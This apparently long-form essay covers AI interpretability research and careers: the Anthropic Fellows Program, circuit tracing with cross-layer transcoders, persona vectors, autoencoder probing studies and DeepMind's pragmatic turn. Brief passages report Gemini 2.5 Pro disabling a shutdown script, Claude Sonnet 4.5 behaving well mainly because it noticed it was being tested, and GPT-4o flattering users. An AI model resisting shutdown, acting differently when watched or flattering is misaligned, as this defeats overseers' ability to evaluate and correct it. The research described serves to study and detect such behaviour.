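The Anthropic Fellows Program began with a pilot for 10 to 15 people, who were due to start in March 2025 and work full-time on AI safety for six months. Anthropic did not officially employ them. It mainly wanted mid-career technical professionals who were new to safety research, and it hoped every fellow would finish as first or joint first author of a paper. According to *Introducing the Anthropic Fellows Program*, fellows received $2,100 a week and shared a research budget of about $10,000 per person per month.

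By the time Anthropic advertised places for May and July 2026, the fellowship lasted four months and paid $3,850 a week, or roughly $65,000 in total. It also provided about $15,000 a month for computing. Fellows work in shared offices in Berkeley or London, or remotely. They need the right to work in the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada, because Anthropic doesn't sponsor visas for fellows. They must be fluent in Python, but they don't need a PhD, a publication or machine learning experience.

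Mentors pitch projects, and each fellow chooses one and develops it with the mentor. The possible mentors for 2026 included Alex Tamkin, Trenton Bricken and Samuel Marks, who had all come to Anthropic from universities within the previous few years. The subjects include interpretability, AI security and model welfare.

MATS is independent of the labs, but Anthropic selects, pays and supervises fellows whom it might later hire. It advertised for people who wanted to reduce catastrophic risks from AI and were interested in a full-time job at the company, so fellows who later take safety jobs there probably had that motivation when they applied.

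### How many fellows Anthropic hires

In the same advertisement, Anthropic reported that over 40% of earlier fellows had received a full-time offer and over 80% had produced papers. Later in 2026, it gave lower figures, reporting that over 35% of fellows from past cohorts had joined the company to work on safety and over 65% of fellows had published work from the fellowship. It also said that more than 200 people had taken part since early 2025.

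The two hiring figures are compatible, since some people turn down offers. The fall in publications may only mean that recent fellows have not had time to publish. The older figure of 80% may also have been unrepresentative, since the University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program*, a listing for its graduate students, attributes it to a single earlier cohort.

The hiring rate of more than 35% for Anthropic's fellowship is high compared with the 14% of Neel Nanda's scholars who were working at frontier labs by 2025. The comparison is rough because Anthropic's figure covers every area of safety and Nanda's covers several labs. A fellowship run by an employer also lets it assess candidates for four months, and some of the fellows it hires would probably have got a job there anyway.

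### Fellowships and placements at other labs

OpenAI (2026) announced a pilot Safety Fellowship in April, to run from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. It is open to researchers, engineers and practitioners from outside the company, and its priorities include robustness, privacy and the oversight of AI agents. Fellows receive a stipend, technical support and access to OpenAI's models, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* (2026). The fellowship's usefulness for interpretability research depends largely on whether that access goes beyond sending prompts and reading the answers.

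Google DeepMind takes doctoral students for temporary placements, such as Timo Kaufmann's six months in London, and some of its researchers supervise fellows at MATS. The two arrangements serve much the same purpose, but only the students on placements join the company's own teams.

### How a cross-layer transcoder works

One of the first interpretability projects by Anthropic's fellows was an open version of a method the company had published in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) showed how to trace the steps by which a model reaches its next word. The method built on the transcoder, a sparse substitute for an MLP layer that Dunefsky and colleagues had explored a year earlier.

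An ordinary transcoder reads the input to one MLP layer and imitates that layer's output. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature still reads from one layer, but it can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. If xₗ is the input at layer l, the features there have activations

aₗ = JumpReLU(W_enc,ₗ xₗ)

where JumpReLU turns every value below a threshold into 0. The reconstruction of the MLP output at layer l adds up contributions from the features at that layer and all earlier ones:

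ŷₗ = W_dec,₁→ₗ a₁ + W_dec,₂→ₗ a₂ + … + W_dec,ₗ→ₗ aₗ

This helps because many models repeatedly write the same information into the residual stream, more strongly each time. Suppose the first MLP layer adds 2 units in a direction that stands for Texas, and the second adds another 3. Ordinary transcoders need a Texas feature in each layer, while a cross-layer transcoder needs only one, with an activation of 1 and outputs of 2 for the first layer and 3 for the second. A diagram of the computation then has one Texas node instead of two.

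The training loss again combines reconstruction error with a penalty for active features. For a feature with activation a, the penalty is

λ × tanh(c × ‖d‖ × a)

where ‖d‖ is the combined length of the feature's output directions, and λ and c are constants that the researchers choose. Including the length means that training can't lower the penalty just by making the directions longer. The function tanh levels off at 1, which reduces shrinkage. If c × ‖d‖ is 1, an activation of 2 costs 0.96λ and an activation of 4 costs 0.999λ, so there is little to gain from making a strong feature weaker.

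The team trained cross-layer transcoders with up to 30 million features on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was one of Anthropic's production models at the time, and with up to 10 million features on a small 18-layer research model. When they replaced all of the small model's MLP layers with the largest transcoder, the most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded easy prompts, on which the model gave the answer a probability of at least 80%, but the replacement is still a poor copy of the model.

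### Building and pruning an attribution graph

Ameisen and colleagues make a separate copy for each prompt to get closer to the real model. They fix the attention patterns at their values from the original run and add back everything the transcoder failed to reconstruct. The copy then gives exactly the same output as the real model on that prompt, though it may compute that output differently.

They draw this computation as an attribution graph. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the reconstruction errors and the most likely outputs. The connection from a source feature s to a target t has the strength

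A = aₛ × w

where aₛ is the source's activation and w is the weight between the two. This is the same calculation as for ordinary transcoders, except that w now adds up the effects through every layer the source writes to. The connections into a feature sum to its total input. If a "say Austin" feature receives 2 from Texas features, 1.5 from features for capitals and 0.5 from error nodes, its input is 4, and an eighth of it has no explanation.

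Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so the next step is pruning. The program works out what share of each node's input comes from each earlier node, ignoring signs, and puts these shares in a matrix A. It then computes

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. The first term covers direct effects, the second covers effects through one intermediate node, and so on.

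Suppose an output gets 75% of its input from feature X and 25% from Y, while X gets 80% of its input from Z and 20% from W. The influences on the output are 0.75 for X, 0.25 for Y, 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6 for Z and 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15 for W, a total of 1.75. X and Z together account for 77% of the total, and adding Y would bring this to 91%. With a limit of 80%, the program keeps X and Z but drops Y, even though Y affects the output directly and Z affects it only through X.

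With the usual settings, pruning leaves about a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the connections. Hundreds of nodes often remain, so researchers read the features and group similar ones by hand.

### From Dallas to Austin

The companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "Austin" to the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The attribution graph showed the model both working out the state first, on a path from Dallas through Texas to Austin, and using a memorised link between the two cities, on a path straight from Dallas to Austin.

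The team then tested the graph on the model itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model output other state capitals. They found features for California using a prompt about Oakland. When they suppressed the Texas features in the original prompt and activated the California ones, the model output "Sacramento".

Some of these experiments are weaker evidence than they seem. Ameisen and colleagues explain that their method of intervening almost guarantees that a direct connection in the graph will look correct, so the real test is whether the later effects follow. They did in the change to "Sacramento". But researchers often have to push a feature well below zero, not just turn it off, before the answer changes, which suggests that the graph captures only part of the mechanism. Over 20 prompts, the correlation between a feature's predicted influence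 in the graphs and the effect of removing it was 0.72.

The examples Lindsey and colleagues published are successes, and they estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Fellows build an open version

Two university students, Dunefsky and Chlenski, had already taken up the idea of the transcoder from Anthropic. Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic then returned to it, and they describe the core logic of their graphs as essentially the same as Dunefsky's. Neither student is an author of the Anthropic paper, but the company could learn the method from the students' publication.

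Anthropic published the mathematics, advice on training and the code for displaying graphs, but not a program for computing the graphs. Two fellows, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, wrote one with Ameisen and Lindsey as mentors. Anthropic released it in May 2025, two months after the original papers, according to its *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025).

*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) lists Hanna under the University of Amsterdam, where he was a doctoral student, and the other three authors under Anthropic. According to a note, Hanna and Piotrowski did the work as fellows, so Piotrowski's Anthropic affiliation doesn't show that he had a permanent job there. Hanna already had experience finding circuits from leading the original study of how GPT-2 completes "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", which Dunefsky and colleagues later re-examined with transcoders.

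The fellows also relied on tools from elsewhere. By default, circuit-tracer runs on Nanda's TransformerLens, but it can also use NNsight, a library from a team that included David Bau. Its first Gemma transcoders came from Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope. Decode Research connected circuit-tracer to Neuronpedia, a website where people can make graphs without writing code.

Hanna and colleagues repeated the Dallas experiment on Gemma 2, a public Google model with 2 billion weights. Before they intervened, the most likely next word was "Austin", with a probability of 44%. After they multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to 10 times their original values, "Sacramento" rose to 30% and "Austin" fell to 9%. They also turned down the features for Spanish in a prompt about Michael Jordan, and the model continued the sentence in English.

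They presented the library at the 2025 BlackboxNLP workshop. It can handle models with up to 14 billion weights, compared with 2 billion in earlier open work. Small models run on a free online service.

An open library for attribution graphs would have appeared without the fellowship, though perhaps with fewer users. *The Circuits Research Landscape*, a joint review by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, reports that the research organisation EleutherAI independently released one and that Goodfire built another for internal use. By the time of the review, people had made over 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia.

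### What researchers have done with the method

Hanna and Aaron Mueller had found that a small Llama model tracks where clauses end. After "Because the suspect changed the file", the next words could be "he was arrested" if "the file" belongs to the first clause, or "was discarded" if it begins the second. Transcoder graphs of the same model showed features for the end of a clause and for the subject of a sentence.

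Circuit-tracer relies on other software to train the transcoders. *CLT-Forge* (2026) provides a library for training cross-layer transcoders. The Tübingen AI Center in Germany and the Vector Institute in Toronto supported its creators, so researchers with academic funding are now building the tools as well as using them.

Others have applied circuit tracing to new kinds of model. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends it to a version of Gemma 3 that takes images as well as text. *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) uses transcoders on models of biological cells. *DifFRACT* (2026) traces circuits in FLUX.1, an image generator. Transcoders matched or slightly outperformed sparse autoencoders in all six configurations tested, much as Dunefsky and colleagues had found with language models.

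Grouping features by hand is slow, and *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a way to automate it. The paper also cites a 2026 study in which Hanna and Ameisen used feature circuits to examine whether models plan rhyming words, so the fellow and his mentor kept working together.

The open release makes it harder to trace influence through people. If Hanna's colleagues in Amsterdam start using attribution graphs, they may have learnt the method from him or from the release, which is available to anyone with a web browser.

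### Persona vectors

Another, more practical project from the programme addressed the problem of a model's personality changing during training. VentureBeat's *New persona vectors from Anthropic* attributes the study to the Fellows Program. According to *Toward Steering LLM Personality*, Runjin Chen and the other researchers came from Anthropic, the University of Texas at Austin, the University of California, Berkeley, and two AI safety organisations, Constellation and Truthful AI.

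A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that stands for a trait, such as flattery. Researchers record the activations when the model shows the trait and when it doesn't, then compare the two. In the simplest form,

v = (average activation with the trait) − (average activation without it)

If the averages are (4, 1) and (1, 1), the vector is (3, 0). Adding it to the activations makes the model flatter more, and subtracting it makes the model flatter less. Researchers can also measure how strongly the activations point in this direction during a conversation. The method takes far less computing than training a transcoder, but, as with a probe, researchers have to name the trait first.

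The main result was a way to prevent a model from acquiring unwanted traits during training. The Decoder's *Persona vectors allow Anthropic to steer language model behaviors* reports that the team added the vector for an unwanted trait while training a model on data that encouraged that trait. They compared this to a vaccine. It probably works because the added vector already supplies the trait, so training changes the weights less to produce it, and researchers can then remove the vector. The model kept its good behaviour, and its score on a standard test of knowledge fell little or not at all. Subtracting the vector after training also worked, but it made the model less capable.

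The team could also use the vectors to find training examples likely to encourage a trait, including some that neither people nor a language model judge had flagged. They tested the method on public models with 7 and 8 billion weights, so larger models might respond differently.

Anthropic's overall hiring rate doesn't show whether Chen or the other fellows who began this line of research took jobs there. Later fellows continued the work. Anthropic's *Assistant axis* describes a study in which researchers from MATS and the Fellows Program mapped many personas in several public models and found a direction associated with behaving like a helpful assistant.

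### Goodfire and other start-ups

Some researchers move to start-ups rather than to universities or frontier labs. Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability, recruits academics, including Ching Fang, who left a postdoc at Harvard to join the company. The university loses a postdoc whether a start-up or a frontier lab hires them, but a count of moves to Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI would leave out moves like Fang's.

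Goodfire does research that a university group might do. It used cross-layer transcoders to study GPT-2 on "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", a version of Hanna's earlier task. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that one feature was active only when the year ended in a number close to 11, and that it favoured larger numbers and suppressed those below 11. Another favoured large numbers whatever the year. A third favoured even numbers after odd ones, which does not help with this task. These findings differ somewhat from Hanna's original circuit, partly because transcoder features respond to such specific inputs.

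In August 2025 Goodfire and Anthropic held a meeting for academic and industry researchers, and Christopher Potts of Stanford wrote a paper for it. Researchers can pick up ideas at such meetings without joining the other organisation's staff, and these conversations leave no record unless someone mentions them in print.

A start-up can offer a full-time research job, but if it has no frontier model of its own, its researchers face much the same limits as those at a university. Goodfire's study used a public model from 2019.

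### Do open tools make a job at a lab less necessary?

People can use the shared tools to learn circuit tracing or apply it to a small public model without joining a lab. Anyone with a browser can now run the Dallas experiment. A student in India or Brazil would need a work permit for one of three other countries to take up an Anthropic fellowship, but can use the company's method without one.

Many university groups can also afford to train a new transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million features for the smaller Gemma 2 model would take about 210 hours on an H100, a powerful AI chip. One with 5 million features for the version with 9 billion weights would take about 3,844 hours. At $3 an hour, the runs would cost about $630 and $11,500, both less than a fellow's monthly computing budget. But a real project would need several attempts,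 and the larger run costs 18 times as much as the smaller one for a model with only 4.5 times as many weights. Memory is another limit. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which uses circuit-tracer, restricted each graph to the 7,500 most influential features.

Fellowships don't usually give people access to a lab's private model weights. Anthropic's fellows mainly use public models and the same interfaces as paying customers. They gain money, time and regular advice from people who know interpretability methods well. A doctoral student who already has a good supervisor and enough computing power gains less from a fellowship than an engineer who is new to the field.

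Some research still has to happen inside a lab. Nobody outside Anthropic could have traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues admit that the mechanisms they found in small models were often less "exciting". Outsiders also can't search a company's private training data with influence functions, as Grosse and his students did, or test whether a safety technique works in an unreleased product.

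The method also has problems that private access does not solve. An attribution graph shows how a model added 57 and 39, but not how it adds numbers in general. Transcoders can also split a meaningful shape, such as a spiral on which a model arranges numbers, into many separate features. Researchers can work on both problems with public models, so a university may be as good a place to solve them as a lab.

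## 2025 to 2026: How the labs' change of priorities reached universities

In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team deprioritized sparse autoencoders, after spending much of the previous year on them. By December it was urging researchers in companies and universities to work on problems where they could measure success, even if they could not explain the whole model. Meanwhile, Anthropic's chief executive had set a target date for making interpretability reliable.

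### Two labs with different goals

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Dario Amodei announced Anthropic's goal that interpretability should be able to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He compared this to a brain scan, in which developers would check a model for problems such as a tendency to lie or seek power, use further training to fix what they found, and scan it again. He warned against training the model directly on the scan's results, because the scan would then no longer be an independent check.

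The date was ambitious even by Amodei's own estimate. He would bet on a full "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, but he feared that extremely powerful systems could arrive in 2026 or 2027. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but he thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, so the team had found perhaps 3% of them.

Neel Nanda, by contrast, has told applicants to his MATS stream that he has grown more pessimistic since mid-2024. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours in July 2025, summarized Nanda's view as being that the most ambitious vision of the field was "probably dead", though that wording is Wiblin's.

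The two positions are closer than they sound, since a scan could detect most problems without explaining everything a model does. They differ over whether a scan that finds nothing could ever be good evidence that nothing is wrong. Researchers would first need to know that their tools missed little, and by early 2025 there were reasons to doubt that this was true of autoencoders.

### Autoencoders against ordinary probes

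Researchers had mostly judged autoencoders by how accurately they rebuilt a model's activations with few active features. Nobody has a list of the concepts a model uses, so researchers couldn't check the features against one. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) instead used a practical task, probing, and tested whether a probe works better on an autoencoder's features than on the activations themselves.

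They collected 113 datasets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline appeared on a newspaper's front page, whether an athlete plays basketball, and whether a sentence is grammatical. They ran each text through the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 and recorded the activations at the last token. The autoencoders came from DeepMind's Gemma Scope. They also repeated their main experiments on a Llama model.

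For each dataset, they ranked the features by

dᵢ = |(average of zᵢ over "yes" examples) − (average of zᵢ over "no" examples)|

where zᵢ is the strength of feature i. A feature that averages 3 on basketball players and 0.5 on other athletes gets a score of 2.5. They kept the top 16 or the top 128 features and trained a logistic regression on them.

Five baselines used the raw activations: logistic regression, logistic regression after reducing the activations to their main directions of variation, a method that copies the labels of the most similar examples, a large collection of decision trees, and a small neural network. The group scored every probe by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random "yes" example above a random "no" example. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect probe scores 1.

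The group then asked whether a researcher who already had the five baselines would gain anything from adding the autoencoder probe. The researcher has to choose a method before seeing the test results, so the group chose the method with the best score on separate validation data and reported its test score. Suppose logistic regression scores 0.90 in validation and 0.88 on the test, and the autoencoder probe scores 0.91 and 0.86. Adding the autoencoder probe would lower the researcher's test score from 0.88 to 0.86, because they would choose it for its higher validation score. If the group had chosen by test score, adding a method could never have lowered the reported score, and almost any new method would have looked useful.

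With plenty of training data, the autoencoder probe did best in validation on 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding it slightly lowered the average result. The group had expected this, because an autoencoder loses some information. They thought it would help when data were poor, since a probe limited to a few meaningful features is less likely to learn something irrelevant. So they cut the training set to as few as two examples, made one answer much rarer than the other, and flipped as many as half the labels. The autoencoder did not help on average in any of these conditions.

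It also did worse than logistic regression when the test examples differed from the training ones. In a task to detect the phrase "living room", the best feature had an AUC of 0.99 on English text, but only 0.64 after the group translated the prompts into French. The feature did not respond to the French phrase at all.

### How the good results disappeared

In 2024, Bricken and his colleagues at Anthropic reported that probes on autoencoder features slightly outperformed ordinary probes. They used a single dataset and took each feature's highest value anywhere in the text, not just its value at the last token. When Kantamneni and Engels also took the highest values, the share of datasets on which autoencoder probes did better rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. The share fell to 8.7% when they let the baseline use the whole text too, with a probe that learns which tokens to attend to.

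Something similar happened when the group used autoencoders to find faults in datasets. One feature seemed to respond to ungrammatical sentences in a well-known dataset, including many labelled as correct. The group had three language models classify 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority vote differed from 25% of the labels. Another feature showed that the AI-written texts in a different dataset ended with a full stop more often than the human-written ones. The group later found that logistic regression could expose the same faults, so neither result still looked like a success for the autoencoder.

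In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the two students admit that they had wanted autoencoders to outperform the alternatives. Nanda suggested one of the checks that removed an apparent advantage for autoencoders. The students still thought autoencoders were more convenient for this kind of investigation, because websites such as Neuronpedia already have descriptions of the features.

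A reader of that post objected that even a perfect autoencoder might do worse than the baselines in this test. The group used the same layer for every task, and the model may not represent every concept clearly there. Some questions may also depend on hundreds of simple features, so a probe with only 16 would fail however good those features were. Someone replied that the fixed layer did favour the baselines a little, and that the results matter less to people who only want to discover unexpected concepts, since an ordinary probe can't do that. The study therefore seems to be good evidence against using autoencoders to detect things that researchers can already name and collect examples of, but much weaker evidence about discovery.

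Other results from the same period looked weaker when compared with simple methods. In the auditing game that Samuel Marks led at Anthropic, searching the training data by meaning was a good alternative to using the autoencoder. Just deleting the gendered words from biographies did well on the task of telling professors from nurses, which Marks had used to demonstrate SHIFT.

### DeepMind's test on harmful requests

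DeepMind's team ran its own comparison on detecting harmful requests from users. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources. They disguised some harmful requests with jailbreaks, text meant to get a model to ignore its rules. They also wrote harmless prompts that looked harmful, for instance by asking the model only to count the words in a dangerous request. The test used jailbreaks and disguises that were not in the training data.

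An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A probe on a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training data. A probe on about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the ordinary probe on the unfamiliar prompts. Further training of the autoencoder on conversations closed about half of the gap. A linear probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations also did worse, so the autoencoder had probably lost information about harmful intent.

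Smith and colleagues were unsure why. The model may have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case the linear probe combines many smaller clues and the autoencoder is working as it should. Alternatively, the model may have the concept and the autoencoder failed to learn it. Either way, the probe worked better and took less compute. The team stopped most of its research on improving autoencoders, speculated that the field had invested too much in them, and had doubts about transcoders too. It kept using autoencoders to investigate odd behaviour and bad data.

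### Did the change begin at the lab?

Kantamneni, Engels and Max Tegmark were at MIT when they wrote the probing study. Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan worked at DeepMind, although the paper doesn't list their affiliations. The two students did the work in Nanda's MATS stream. According to the paper's contribution statement, Engels came up with the test of adding one tool to a set, he and Kantamneni ran the experiments, and Nanda gave "leadership, direction, and advice throughout".

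People from the university and the lab produced the MIT study together, so it was neither a university finding that persuaded the lab nor a lab opinion that students later adopted. It clearly affected the lab's decision, because Smith and colleagues wrote that their own results were disheartening but not enough by themselves to make them change direction, and cited the MIT study as one of several others that had persuaded them. But Nanda and Rajamanoharan helped write both studies, so the two are less independent than studies by separate groups would have been.

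Doubts about autoencoders had also appeared outside DeepMind. In 2024, Maheep Chaudhary and Atticus Geiger found that autoencoder features were worse than plain neurons at separating facts about geography. Geiger had been swapping activations between examples at Stanford since 2020, and he compared the new method with a simple one without prompting from DeepMind.

Engels then joined DeepMind, and he is listed second, after Nanda, on the team's statement of its new approach. He had already worked with his new colleagues on the probing study, so the move itself probably changed little.

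### What DeepMind asked other researchers to do

That statement, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, came out around 1 December 2025, and Nanda presented it in a talk the next day (*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*). The team advises researchers to start with a "North Star", a real goal that would help make very powerful AI safe, and then choose a proxy task that they can measure on today's models and that would show progress towards that goal. It recommends trying the simplest methods first and inventing new ones only when those fail.

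The team's favourite example came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved 0% of the time on Anthropic's usual tests, largely because it had become good at noticing when it was being tested. When Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a direction representing this awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They found the direction by comparing activations on only two prompts. Features from autoencoders, which had taken years of work to develop, did no better.

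In another example, DeepMind's researchers explained a model's behaviour without examining its internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down, which looked like self-preservation. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and concluded that it was confused, because it had been told both to finish some maths problems and to allow the shutdown. When they changed the prompt to make clear that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

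This advice only partly suits university groups. Prompts, probes and steering need little computing power, as DeepMind points out. But the team no longer regards small models such as GPT-2 small as a good default, because findings from them may not hold for frontier models. Students learnt circuit analysis on GPT-2 small for years because it needs little computing power. Some of the most promising material is also private, such as the records of Gemini 3 Pro's training, in which DeepMind found signs that the model treated its situation as a possible test.

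Nanda once explained that careful mechanistic work fitted badly into academic machine learning because the field rewarded higher benchmark scores. His team now wants interpretability researchers to show measurable success on a task. It says a proxy task need not be a dull benchmark, and finding a hidden goal in a model is a more interesting target than a percentage on a standard test. A doctoral student might still see little difference between this standard and the earlier academic preference.

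One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* on the Alignment Forum argued that this kind of planning steers people away from important science, since Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for, especially within ten years. DeepMind allows curiosity-driven work, but recommends that researchers spend no more than about two weeks on it before looking for a task that would test their ideas. Lindsey told the team that he finds such tasks useful at the end of a project and less so during it. His group spent a month or two exploring what makes a model act like an assistant before it found anything it could measure. DeepMind replies that his group has unusually good judgement and early access to new models, so there is nearly always something for it to find. Few university groups have that access, though a tenured professor can explore for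 longer than two weeks.

### Potts's defence of interpretability

Christopher Potts, one of the Stanford researchers behind the 2020 work on negation, wrote a defence of interpretability research for the meeting that Goodfire and Anthropic held in August 2025. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025) answers several common criticisms. Potts rejects the claim that neural networks are too complicated to understand, arguing that people built them and can inspect every part, while biologists persist in studying much messier systems. He also responds to the view that engineers need results and not theories, saying that structural engineers would not want to do without models of wind.

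He also argues that interpretability has improved models. In 2013 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus made pictures of what a network had learnt and used them to design a better image classifier. More recently, the discovery of induction heads helped researchers design state space models, an alternative to the Transformer. Studies of how Transformers represent the position of a word led to designs that can handle much longer texts.

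These examples are persuasive, but Potts makes his case easier by defining interpretability broadly. He includes almost any careful study of how a network behaves, even informal studies by engineers who would not call themselves interpretability researchers. A sceptic could accept every example and still doubt that research on circuits or autoencoders was worth the money.

Potts mostly agrees with the critics on safety. When an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering in 2025, people noticed from its answers, and OpenAI fixed the problem by changing the model's training and instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody found a circuit for flattery. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, Potts would spend heavily on people trying to make it misbehave, and invest in interpretability for the longer term. By December, DeepMind could point to the repaired tests of Sonnet 4.5,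 which come close to the success story he said was missing. In that case too, behavioural tests showed something odd before anyone looked inside the model.

He advised the field to work on deeper theory, study things people care about, improve models in more concrete ways and "diversify away from AI safety". DeepMind would agree with the second and third points but would hardly agree with the last, since it wants researchers to choose their problems for the sake of safety.

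### What university researchers took up

In May 2026, Orgad, Barez and colleagues proposed in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that interpretability be judged by whether it helps people make concrete decisions outside the field. They argue that the field lacks suitable evaluation criteria more than it lacks new methods. DeepMind had made a very similar argument five months earlier. The co-authors include Naomi Saphra, Sarah Wiegreffe and Mor Geva, who all belong to the NLP tradition.

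NLP researchers had been questioning their own methods since at least 2018, when they compared probes on trained and random representations, so they didn't necessarily get the idea from DeepMind. In 2019 Wiegreffe took part in a dispute over whether attention weights, which show how much a model draws on each part of its input, explain its answers. DeepMind also acknowledges that academics helped it reach its conclusions. But most of the older criticisms concerned whether an explanation was true of the model, while the newer ones concern whether it is useful. A correct account of how GPT-2 small completes a sentence may be no use to anyone, and a rough direction in a model's activations can repair a safety test even if nobody fully understands it. NLP researchers can fairly claim to have raised the question of truth years earlier, but they have a weaker claim to the question of usefulness.

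The change reached universities most directly through MATS, since trainees who take their projects back to a university also bring the new priorities. DeepMind's statement presents several projects by Nanda's trainees as examples for others to follow. Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang wanted to stop a model from learning a misleading clue that appears in every training example, without changing the data. After several failures, they removed the directions for the unwanted concept from the activations during training. Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin compared a reasoning model with the simpler model it came from, and noticed that the two differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait". The simpler model could go back and correct itself quite well, but was bad at timing this. When they used the reasoning model to decide the timing, the simpler model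 recovered much of the reasoning model's performance.

Many academics continued their existing work. In 2026 researchers with support from Tübingen and Toronto published software for training cross-layer transcoders, although DeepMind had doubted that transcoders would transform the field. Anthropic was still working on both transcoders and autoencoders, so the labs had no shared position for universities to follow. Many doctoral projects also take longer than the year or so in which DeepMind changed its mind.

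### Six directions in one survey

The survey by Barez and colleagues shows how far interpretability had divided by mid-2026. It describes six research orientations.

| Orientation | What researchers try to do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | Make progress on a measurable task that matters for safety, by any method | The result may not explain the model |
| Ambitious | Explain a model's computation completely | Very high cost, and tools that still fall far short |
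| Developmental | Describe mathematically how abilities form during training | Needs copies of the model from many stages of training |
| Across time | Predict what training will produce and prevent bad outcomes | Outsiders rarely control how a large model is trained |
| Introspective | Teach a model to report on its own workings | Reports can be convincing and false |
| Automated | Use AI systems to find and explain features and circuits | One system's mistakes affect everything it analyses |

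Barez and colleagues credit the pragmatic approach to Nanda's team. DeepMind's term had thus spread through a published post to a university-led survey by the following year. They do not recommend a single approach. For the ambitious approach, they cite Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's 2024 study of autoencoders. Like the pragmatic camp, Gao wants researchers to measure their progress. He would start with lenient standards and make them stricter as methods improve.

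Neither lab had much influence on some of the other directions. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI is a leading advocate of studying models across time. She and her co-authors criticise training a model first and suppressing its bad behaviour afterwards. One alternative is to filter dangerous information out of the training data, so that the model needs far more additional training to learn it. Barez, who is at Oxford and the company Martian, has argued for automated systems that let experts in other fields question and correct a model.

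The survey also cites calls from 2025 and 2026, including one from a workshop's organisers, for claims that other researchers can reproduce and could in principle disprove. It criticises how often people accept an interpretation because it sounds plausible. For each safety task, it considers whether a method that ignores the model's internals would do as well, the same question Kantamneni and Engels asked about the autoencoder.

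### Who accepted the safety argument

Researchers can change how they test a method without changing why they do the research, as the probing study shows. Its approach is thoroughly pragmatic, and it mentions detecting deception as one use of probes, but the datasets it describes are mostly about topics such as headlines, sports and New York boroughs. DeepMind tested its own probes on harmful requests. The academics who later argued for "actionable" research did not mention safety in their abstract. A researcher can agree that interpretability should be useful but have better medicine or software in mind.

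Barez and colleagues accept the safety argument. Their subtitle names AI safety, and they call it one of the defining challenges of our time. They include university NLP researchers such as Saphra, Geva and Shay Cohen, whose field had mostly justified its work on scientific grounds, so the paper shows a real change in what such researchers will publicly endorse. It is weaker evidence of what motivates each of them, because more than two dozen coauthors had to settle on one introduction. They also write that many studies rest on the assumption that understanding a model makes it safer, and that this assumption is "largely untested", which they would have had little reason to point out if they had adopted safety only as a slogan.

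The same survey gives reasons for studying model internals that are unrelated to safety. One is curiosity about a complicated system in which, unlike in a brain, researchers can inspect every part. Another is that they might discover something new, such as strategies that a chess model might have learned and its makers don't know. Potts also cites linguistics and cognitive science as reasons. Academics with these motives were studying model internals before the labs became interested, and would probably continue if the labs stopped.

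It is much harder to identify researchers who only adopted the label or took the funding, because they don't advertise it and acknowledgements don't reveal it. Engels had a fellowship from the US National Science Foundation while he did the probing study through a safety programme, and neither fact establishes his motives. Other people also apply the labels to researchers. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers worked on pragmatic interpretability. It names, among others, Amodei, whose stated goal was more ambitious than DeepMind's, and the philosopher David Chalmers. Such a broad list is weak evidence of who had changed their research or why.

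Amodei appealed directly to academics, and to neuroscientists in particular, to work on interpretability. He wrote that it suited academics because it resembled basic science and often needed little computing power. He also complained of "cultural resistance" in universities, citing reports, which he qualified with "if true", that a major conference had rejected a popular workshop on mechanistic interpretability on what seemed to be a pretext. Even if the reports were accurate, the rejection could reflect the old dispute over neglected NLP research as easily as hostility to safety.

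### Did the alignment community turn away?

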